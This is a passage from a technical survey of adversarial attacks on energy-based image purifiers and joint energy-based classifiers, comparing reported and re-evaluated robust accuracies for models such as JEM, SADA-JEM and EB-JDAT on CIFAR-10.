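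No one has been able to run a meaningful exact-gradient test on the original leaky-ReLU network, so it has not passed one. The remaining evidence suggests that it is about as weak as its smooth copy. Under BPDA with adaptive step sizes, the smooth copy kept 55.1% accuracy and the original 53.5%. Their natural accuracies were 84.5% and 81.1%, and both used the same classifier design. If the original were truly robust at around 50%, replacing leaky ReLU with a nearly identical function would have to destroy most of that robustness while barely changing the other two measurements, which seems unlikely.

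The smooth network came from a separate training run, so small differences in the activation could have led to a different energy function, with lower ridges between classes. One smooth network is also a small sample.

The quickest way to find out would be a transfer test. Du and colleagues save their attacked images, so one could take the images that fooled the smooth network, purify them with the original network, and classify the results. Purifying an image 50 times takes 27 seconds, so all 510 would take less than four hours. A result near 6% would answer the question, but one near 50% would be inconclusive because adversarial images often fail to transfer between models.

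In that case the next step would be to attack the original network directly, using the real leaky ReLU in the forward pass and the derivatives of the smooth activation only in the backward pass. This is BPDA applied to each activation function instead of to the whole chain. It would take about as long as the existing attack.

Both tricks have worked in attacks on explanation maps, which show which pixels influenced a classifier's decision. Many of these maps are gradients, so manipulating one also requires second derivatives, which vanish in a ReLU network. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth function, to find the altered image, then tests that image on the original network. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) makes the same substitution, and its images also worked against the original ReLU network. *Interpretable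 Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) smooths only the backward pass. None of these attacks needs a retrained model, and *Explaining Explanations* (2020) cites a proof that swapping ReLU for softplus in a trained network barely changes its outputs or first derivatives.

Another option takes little compute and needs no second derivatives. Croce and colleagues attacked a different iterative purifier by averaging the classifier's gradient over the intermediate and final images, so that the attack pushed the whole path towards a wrong label. Together with a longer attack, this reduced accuracy from a reported 51.0% to 3.7%.

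They also recommend gradient-free attacks such as Square, which uses only the classifier's scores, and RayS, which uses only its labels. They gave RayS 10,000 queries per image against one defence. Shattered gradients don't affect these attacks, so if thorough attempts failed, that would be real evidence of robustness. But the attacks are slow. With 15 chains per query, at the speed Hill and colleagues reported, 10,000 queries would take more than five hours per image, and 100 images would take one graphics card over three weeks. The noise in each query's result would also make small improvements hard to detect. It is more practical to run a transfer test first and then use a smoothed backward pass.

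Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work. They did not attack the 2022 models either, so those models' robust accuracies of 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 41.8% on ImageNet still come from BPDA attacks.

### The vanishing-gradient explanation

Besides the missing second derivative, Du and colleagues give another reason the smooth network is easier to attack. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.05, so a signal that passes through five layers of negative units shrinks to 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. In their view, BPDA fails because it does not fix this shrinkage, and the smooth activation gives a more stable gradient.

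The paper's own formula for the smooth activation is evidence against blaming small slopes. The activation has a slope of only 0.02 for clearly negative inputs, so five layers shrink the signal to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, a hundred times smaller than in the original network. If small slopes were the problem, the smooth network would be harder to attack than the original.

The estimate is also a worst case, since it assumes negative inputs at all five layers. Signals on paths with positive inputs pass through at nearly full strength, and in a network with many units these paths contribute most of the gradient. Even if the whole gradient were very small, an ℓ∞ attack would barely be affected, because it uses only the sign of each gradient component.

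More simply, BPDA never sends a gradient backwards through the energy network, so the size of the slopes there cannot be what weakens it.

Gradients shrink over the 1,500 steps of the chain, by a factor of about 2,000 along the narrow direction in the example above. This helps the attacker, because the small gradient correctly shows that perturbing the image in that direction would barely change the chain's output.

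### Does chaos protect the defence?

In 2020 Hill and colleagues explained the weakness of BPDA differently, arguing that "informative attack gradients cannot be generated through chaotic transformation".

On the smooth network, an attack using the exact gradient reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 6.1% with only 20 chains per attack step. Strong chaos would have prevented this. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.01 per step, the backward vector would grow by a factor of about three million over the chain, in a direction that depended mostly on the noise, and the average of 20 such vectors would be close to random. The smooth chain must therefore be weakly chaotic near the test images or not chaotic at all, though nobody has published its exponent.

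The exponent that Hill and colleagues measured depends on the size of the gap they used, so it can't support the argument that the original chain is more chaotic than the copy.

The argument has a deeper problem, which applies to both networks. Chaos describes two chains that receive the same noise, but the attacker and the defender both draw fresh noise for every chain, so two runs from the same image end in different places even without chaos. How much an altered image changes the average prediction F depends on how much it changes the distribution of possible results. A Langevin step can't make the distributions from the original and altered images easier to tell apart, so a chain may magnify the gap between two runs with the same noise and still make the distributions more alike.

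Chaos could make the attacker's gradient estimate noisier, and the attacker would then need more chains. But Hill and colleagues found that BPDA gained very little beyond 20 to 30 chains. This would be surprising if chaotic noise limited the attack, because the attack should keep improving as more chains average out the noise. The early plateau is more consistent with an attack that follows the wrong direction.

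Randomness seems to offer some protection in diffusion purifiers. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also computed exact gradients with checkpointing, and they attribute much of the purifiers' robustness to their random noise. Kassis and colleagues similarly suggest that the noise dilutes changes to individual pixels, so that a typical attack fails on many of the random paths. This protection does not depend on chaos, and an attacker can still average over more paths or look for changes that work on most of them. Averaging over 20 paths was enough against the smooth Langevin purifier.

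## Classifiers trained as energy-based models

A Langevin purifier and the classifier it protects are two separate networks. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) trained a single network to do both jobs, which they called a joint energy-based model (JEM). They reported that it resisted attacks much better than an ordinary classifier, and that running ten Langevin steps from the submitted image made it nearly as robust as a classifier with standard adversarial training. Stronger attacks later reduced its accuracy to between 6% and 10% at a perturbation size of 8/255. A joint model from 2025 keeps about 66% accuracy, mostly because it was trained on attacked images.

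### The energy hidden in the logits

A classifier f gives an image x one logit per class, written f(x)[y] for class y. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_k exp(f(x)[k])

Grathwohl and colleagues used the same logits to define the probability of an image and a label together:

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Z is an unknown constant, as in any energy-based model, but here it sums over all images and all labels. Adding up p(x, y) over the labels gives the density of the image alone, p(x) = Σ_k exp(f(x)[k]) / Z. This has the usual form exp(−U(x))/Z, with the energy

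U(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f(x)[k])

The log-sum-exp on the right is slightly above the largest logit, so an image has low energy when at least one class has a high logit. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax formula, so the new definition doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

Ordinary training does not determine this energy. Adding the same number to all the logits of an image multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with three classes:

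| | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Probabilities | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | −4.07 |
| All logits raised by 3 | 7, 4, 3 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | −7.07 |

Both versions classify the photograph as a cat with the same confidence, but the second gives it e³ ≈ 20 times as much unnormalised probability. Raising the logits of every image by 3 would also multiply Z by e³ and leave the density unchanged, so the shift matters only if it differs between images. JEM training adds control over how high one image's logits are relative to another's.

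### Training on labels and samples together

The logarithm of p(x, y) splits into log p(y|x) + log p(x), which gives the training loss

L = −log p(y|x) + U(x) − U(x⁻)

Here x⁻ is a sample from the model. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the other two lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of samples. Grathwohl and colleagues split the loss this way because short sampling chains bias the energy terms, while the network can compute the classification term exactly.

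IGEBM, an earlier model by Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch, learned a separate density p(x|y) for each class. Each density has its own unknown normalizing constant, so the model cannot turn them into class probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues attribute IGEBM's 49.1% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 to this. When they trained JEM with the p(x|y) objective, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 30.1%.

JEM uses the WRN-28-10 design without batch normalisation. Removing batch normalisation alone raised the ordinary classifier's error from 4.2% to 6.4%. JEM keeps a persistent bank of 10,000 images. At each update, every sample starts from an image in the bank or, with a probability of 5%, from uniform noise, and runs for 20 steps. A chain therefore lasts 20/0.05 = 400 steps on average. One step takes about as much computation as one update of ordinary classifier training, so the chains account for most of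 JEM's 36 hours of training on a single GPU.

The sampler is a Langevin step in name only:

x becomes x − ∇U(x) + 0.01z

A true Langevin step with noise of size 0.01 would multiply the gradient by 0.00005. JEM multiplies it by 1, which is 20,000 times larger, so its chains are close to plain gradient descent. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer a valid MCMC sampler, but explain that with the correct ratio, the noise overwhelms the gradient whenever the steps are large enough to be useful.

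The class of a generated image also depended on the age of its chain. Young chains almost always produced frogs, and old ones almost always produced cars. The model assigned cars the highest density of any class, and the 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars. This is a bad sign for purification, because a long chain might turn photographs of other classes into cars.

### Why training diverges, and what helped

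Joint training adds a second objective to energy-based training and is also unstable. Grathwohl and colleagues' runs regularly diverged. Sometimes an image from the bank had higher energy than fresh noise and a gradient orders of magnitude larger than those of the other images in the batch, which made the model diverge. Clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and ignoring such images either failed or made the model worse. Lowering the learning rate and taking more Langevin steps worked but slowed training. The researchers usually restarted from a saved copy of the network with a different random seed. Late in training, when restarts helped less, they raised the number of Langevin steps from 20 to 40.

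Chains that started from fresh noise at every update were more stable, but they needed at least 80 steps, and even these runs eventually diverged.

*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) compares attempts to fix this. JEM++, by two of the same researchers, clips gradients, starts new chains from a distribution fitted to the training images, and brings back batch normalisation. It also speeds up sampling with a shortcut from adversarial training. The 2022 paper's model, SADA-JEM, makes two further changes.

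The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, moves the weights a short distance before each update in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Yang and colleagues had plotted how the energies of several models varied with their weights and found JEM's energy landscape to be by far the sharpest.

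Second, SADA-JEM uses random cropping and padding, which help a classifier generalise, only for classification. JEM also applied them to its generative term, so it learned to generate cropped and padded images. In a comparison with ten steps per update, restricting them to classification lowered the FID of JEM++ from 37.1 to 12.9, and adding sharpness-aware minimisation then raised accuracy from 93.6% to 96.0%.

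| Model | Steps per update | Natural accuracy | FID | Regularly diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 20 | 92.9% | 38.4 | yes |
| JEM++ | 5 | 91.1% | 37.9 | yes |
| JEM++ | 20 | 94.1% | 38.0 | no |
| SADA-JEM | 5 | 95.5% | 9.4 | no |
| SADA-JEM | 20 | 96.1% | 13.1 | no |
| Ordinary classifier | none | 96.2% | – | no |

SADA-JEM nearly closes the accuracy gap to an ordinary classifier, but it is even further from a Langevin model than JEM is. It sets the noise to zero, and its images get worse as the chains get longer. That is fine for a generator that always takes five steps, but not for a purifier.

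VERA, another successor, trains a second network to supply the samples instead of running chains. It reached 93.2% accuracy and an FID of 30.5 on CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues ran its code on CIFAR-100, changing one setting lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 48.7%, so it needs careful tuning.

*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek et al., 2026) describes later work on JEM as either keeping the sampling loop or replacing it with a generator. It also tests a third option, energy discrepancy, which compares the energy of each training example with that of randomly perturbed copies. On tabular data, its energy-based models classified competitively but generated less realistic records than the other kinds of joint model.

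### The resemblance to adversarial training

Grathwohl and colleagues had a reason to expect robustness from a classifier trained on its own samples. Both JEM training and adversarial training use gradients to find an image that strongly activates some output of the network, then change the weights to weaken that response. The logits make the comparison exact. Writing U(x, y) = −f(x)[y] for the energy of an image together with a label, the classification loss is

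−log p(y|x) = U(x, y) − U(x)

An attacker who raises this loss therefore raises the energy of the image paired with its correct label and lowers U(x), the energy of the image alone. Adversarial training then lowers the loss on the attacked image, which raises its U(x) again. In JEM training, the chain likewise lowers U(x), and the weight update then raises it where the chain ends. An attack thus resembles a noiseless chain with an extra term that moves the image away from its correct label.

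Adversarially trained classifiers can also generate recognisable images. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) explains this by treating adversarial training and sampling as parts of one probabilistic framework. In a related test, Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the image until a network was more than 90% sure that it showed a car. The result was unstructured noise with an ordinary classifier, had some structure but still looked unrealistic with an adversarially trained one, and contained recognisable parts of cars with JEM.

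However, the two methods change the network in different regions of image space. Adversarial training uses images within 8/255 of a training photograph, while JEM's chains have no such limit and start from noise or from the bank. The strongest ℓ∞ attack moves an image only about a twelfth of the distance from a photograph to a noise image. JEM training may never affect the network's behavior in the small region around each photograph where attacks take place, so one would expect it to give much less protection.

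The effect of the number of sampling steps on robustness is also consistent with this account. Yang and colleagues found that more steps per update made SADA-JEM considerably less robust, although its natural accuracy rose slightly. According to an explanation they cite from another group, short chains stop some way from the real images, and raising the energy there leaves a smooth slope around the data. Longer chains end closer to real images, so the same update makes the energy steeper right next to them. Crum and colleagues found the opposite for purifiers, because the extra sampling keeps a long defence chain stable.

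### What the first tests reported

Du and Mordatch had already used IGEBM's energy function as a defence. They ran Langevin steps from the submitted image, staying within a small ball around it, and then classified the result. In their tests, the attacker could not compute gradients through these steps. Grathwohl and colleagues let the attacker do so, both for JEM and when they re-tested IGEBM.

Grathwohl et al. attacked 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images using PGD with 20 random starts and 40 steps each. For the versions of JEM with one or ten Langevin steps, they averaged the log probabilities over five chains. Robustness rose with the number of Langevin steps. With ten, JEM still classified nearly half of the images correctly at a perturbation size of 8/255, about as many as a model trained with standard adversarial training. They expected longer chains to help more but lacked the compute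 to run the attacks.

To check that the gradients were not misleading, Grathwohl and colleagues also ran two attacks that use no gradients. Both did worse than PGD, and they concluded that their model was not "cheating" through vanishing gradients. The test shows only that the gradients carried some information, not that 40 steps of PGD came close to the strongest possible attack.

IGEBM was surprisingly robust to large perturbations under the new attack. With ten steps, it was more robust than JEM above 12/255 and than an adversarially trained network above 18/255, despite its poor natural accuracy.

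### Stronger attacks on the same models

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and tested JEM on all 10,000 test images. They estimated the originally reported accuracies from Grathwohl and colleagues' plots:

| Langevin steps | Natural accuracy | 4/255, reported | 4/255, AutoAttack | 8/255, reported | 8/255, AutoAttack |
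|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% | 50.8% | 42.6% | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 67.1% | 45.5% | 41.8% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 72.6% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% |

Croce and Hein computed their attacks on the version without Langevin steps and reused the same images on the other two. Ten steps raised accuracy by only 3.5 points at 8/255, even though the attack did not account for them. An attack that accounted for the steps could only lower the 9.9% accuracy further.

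The drop from 19.8% to 6.4% at zero steps needs another explanation, since that version has no chain to interfere with the attack. Sampling error with 300 images would account for only two or three points. One of the attacks in AutoAttack uses the same classification loss as ordinary PGD but adapts its step size over 100 steps. That attack alone reduced accuracy to 7.2%, so the original PGD attack probably ran for too few steps or used unsuitable step sizes.

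JEM kept 42.6% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255 without any Langevin steps. Training on generated samples makes a classifier harder to attack than ordinary training does, but the advantage nearly disappears at the usual limit.

A few months later, Hill and colleagues ran PGD on the classifier part of both older models and then purified the attacked images with chains of up to 1,500 steps. The table gives natural accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

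| Model | No steps | 10 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.8% / 9.3% | 90.9% / 12.6% | 75.5% / 23.8% |
| IGEBM | 47.1% / 32.2% | 48.9% / 36.7% | 48.7% / 37.5% |
| Hill and colleagues' purifier | 95.3% / 0% | 95.9% / 0.01% | 84.1% / 78.9% |

This attack also ignored the chain, yet it matched or beat the original attacks, which went through the chain. Grathwohl and colleagues were right that more steps would help JEM, but 1,500 steps restored few images and lowered natural accuracy by 17 percentage points. Hill and colleagues attribute the weak results to non-convergent training. Long chains from both older models produce oversaturated images, and JEM's training chains lasted only 400 steps on average.

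Under attack, IGEBM still correctly classified about two thirds of the images that it had classified correctly without attack, a high share for a model trained without attacks. Its accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 1,500 steps, which is expected if the ball keeps every sample close to the submitted image. However, the 32.2% accuracy was measured only against PGD, and JEM's results show how much a stronger attack can lower such accuracy.

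### One network in two roles

JEM's chain has a further weakness, which follows from the formula for the energy. Its gradient is

−∇U(x) = Σ_k p(k|x) ∇f(x)[k]

Each Langevin step raises every logit in proportion to the probability the classifier already gives that class. If an attack has made the network confident in a wrong label, the chain starts by making the image look more like the wrong class.

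Suppose an attack changes the logits of the cat photograph from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 1 and 5. The network now assigns a probability of 93.6% to ship, and the direction that raises the ship logit gets the same weight in the Langevin gradient. The energy has also fallen from −4.07 to −5.07, so the model assigns the attacked image 2.7 times the probability density of the original photograph.

PGD maximizes a loss that contains the term −U(x), so attacking a JEM tends to lower the image's energy, making it more probable under the model than the clean image. This undermines Grathwohl and colleagues' justification for purification, which was that the chain moves improbable images to more probable ones nearby. A separate purifier does not have this problem when the attacker targets only the classifier, because its energy function does not share the classifier's mistakes. We can't tell from Hill and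 colleagues' comparison how much of JEM's failure comes from this problem and how much from oversaturation, because the two models also differ in size and training.

### Training on attacked images as well

If generated samples resemble attacks but lie in the wrong place, the obvious remedy is to train on real attacks as well. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) combined adversarial training with JEM's training on CIFAR-10 and reported more stable training, better robustness and better images than JEM.

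Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, went further with a method called EB-JDAT. It models three things together: the clean image x, its attacked copy x̃ and the label y. The loss has three parts:

- The classification loss on the attacked image, as in adversarial training.
- The energy gap between the attacked image and the clean one. A five-step attack within 8/255 first looks for a high-energy copy, and the weight update then pulls that copy's energy down towards the original's.
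- The JEM comparison between real images and Langevin samples.

The finished model classifies an image directly, with no chain beforehand. Jiang and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 alongside other joint and energy-based models. JEAT adds attacked images to JEM training, and WEAT treats TRADES as an energy-based method:

| Model | Trained on attacked images | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
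|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | no | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| JEM++ | no | 93.7% | 41.1% | 37.1 |
| SADA-JEM | no | 96.0% | 29.6% | 17.4 |
| JEAT | yes | 85.2% | 28.4% | 38.2 |
| WEAT | yes | 83.4% | 49.0% | 30.7 |
| EB-JDAT, built on JEM++ | yes | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |
| EB-JDAT, built on SADA-JEM | yes | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 |

The paper's introduction gives 68.76% as the AutoAttack result, but its comparison table lists it under a weaker 20-step PGD attack. The best of nine adversarial training methods that Jiang and colleagues tested on the same network reached 55.5%. EB-JDAT also beat a method that trains on a million images from a diffusion model, which reached 63.4%, and it took about 67 GPU-hours compared with an estimated 1,438 for that method. EB-JDAT is still about nine points below the best model on RobustBench. Its accuracy was 35.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 32.4% on 100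 ImageNet classes shrunk to 64×64 pixels.

To find where the robustness comes from, Jiang and colleagues trained the JEM++ version with different parts of the loss:

| Parts of the loss | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial classification only | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
| Plus the energy gap | 89.8% | 64.7% | 42.6 |
| Plus Langevin samples | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |

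Adversarial classification alone gives 63.0 of the model's 64.6 points of robust accuracy. The energy gap adds less than two points, and the Langevin samples add none, though they slightly improve natural accuracy and image quality. The energy terms matter more for generating images and for training stability. Without them, training collapsed at epoch 41 of 100.

It is less clear why the first row is so high. Adversarial classification on its own beat all nine standard methods by at least seven points, and the experiment doesn't isolate what else in the training recipe helped.

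JEM++ and SADA-JEM kept 41.1% and 29.6% accuracy, respectively, even though neither was trained on attacked images. One possible reason is that their chains are short and, unlike JEM's, start new samples from a distribution fitted to real images, which may bring the samples closer to attacked images. But Yang and colleagues found SADA-JEM about as robust as JEM under PGD, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured 43.6% accuracy for SADA-JEM and 7.3% for JEM. SADA-JEM lost another 14 points when Jiang and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack, so an attack designed for the model might lower its accuracy further.

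Jiang and colleagues also compared each photograph's energy with that of its attacked copy. The gap averaged 10.2 for an ordinary classifier, 5.9 for JEM, 1.5 for standard adversarial training and 0.9 for EB-JDAT, and the classifiers with smaller gaps were more robust. This pattern may not support the energy view, because their energy plots use U(x, y), which is minus the logit of the correct class. If the gap uses it too, it only measures how far an attack lowers that logit, and a classifier whose correct logit hardly moves is robust almost by definition.

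The checks for masked gradients were mostly reassuring. Accuracy fell from 80.3% at 4/255 to 2.3% at 32/255, longer attacks did slightly better than one-step attacks, and averaging over random runs made no difference. The gradient-free Square attack left accuracy at 70.7%, so it was weaker than the gradient attacks, as it should be if gradients are not masked.

FAB, the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, left EB-JDAT with an oddly high accuracy of 90.5%, which means that it found essentially no adversarial images. Among the 28 CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's main comparison, FAB failed completely on only one, a network with a discontinuous activation function whose accuracy their other attacks reduced to 18.5%. The explanation may be harmless, because FAB stops right at the class boundary, where a little random noise can restore the correct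 label. Croce and Hein saw FAB do badly on JEM, which adds slight noise to its images. If EB-JDAT also adds noise, its FAB result is weak evidence either way.

A test with attacks transferred from another network doesn't settle the question, because the supplement doesn't state how large the perturbations could be. EB-JDAT kept about 39% accuracy and TRADES about 22%. TRADES keeps 53% under AutoAttack at about 8/255, so the transferred perturbations were probably larger than that.

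Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, replace the Langevin sampler in JEM training with a procedure based on adversarial training, citing JEM's unstable training and weak robustness. A network trained to contrast real images with images produced by adversarial attacks learns where real images lie, but not how probable each one is. It can classify robustly and generate images, but a long Langevin chain run on it has no reliable steady state to approach, so a purifier would still need a different kind of training.
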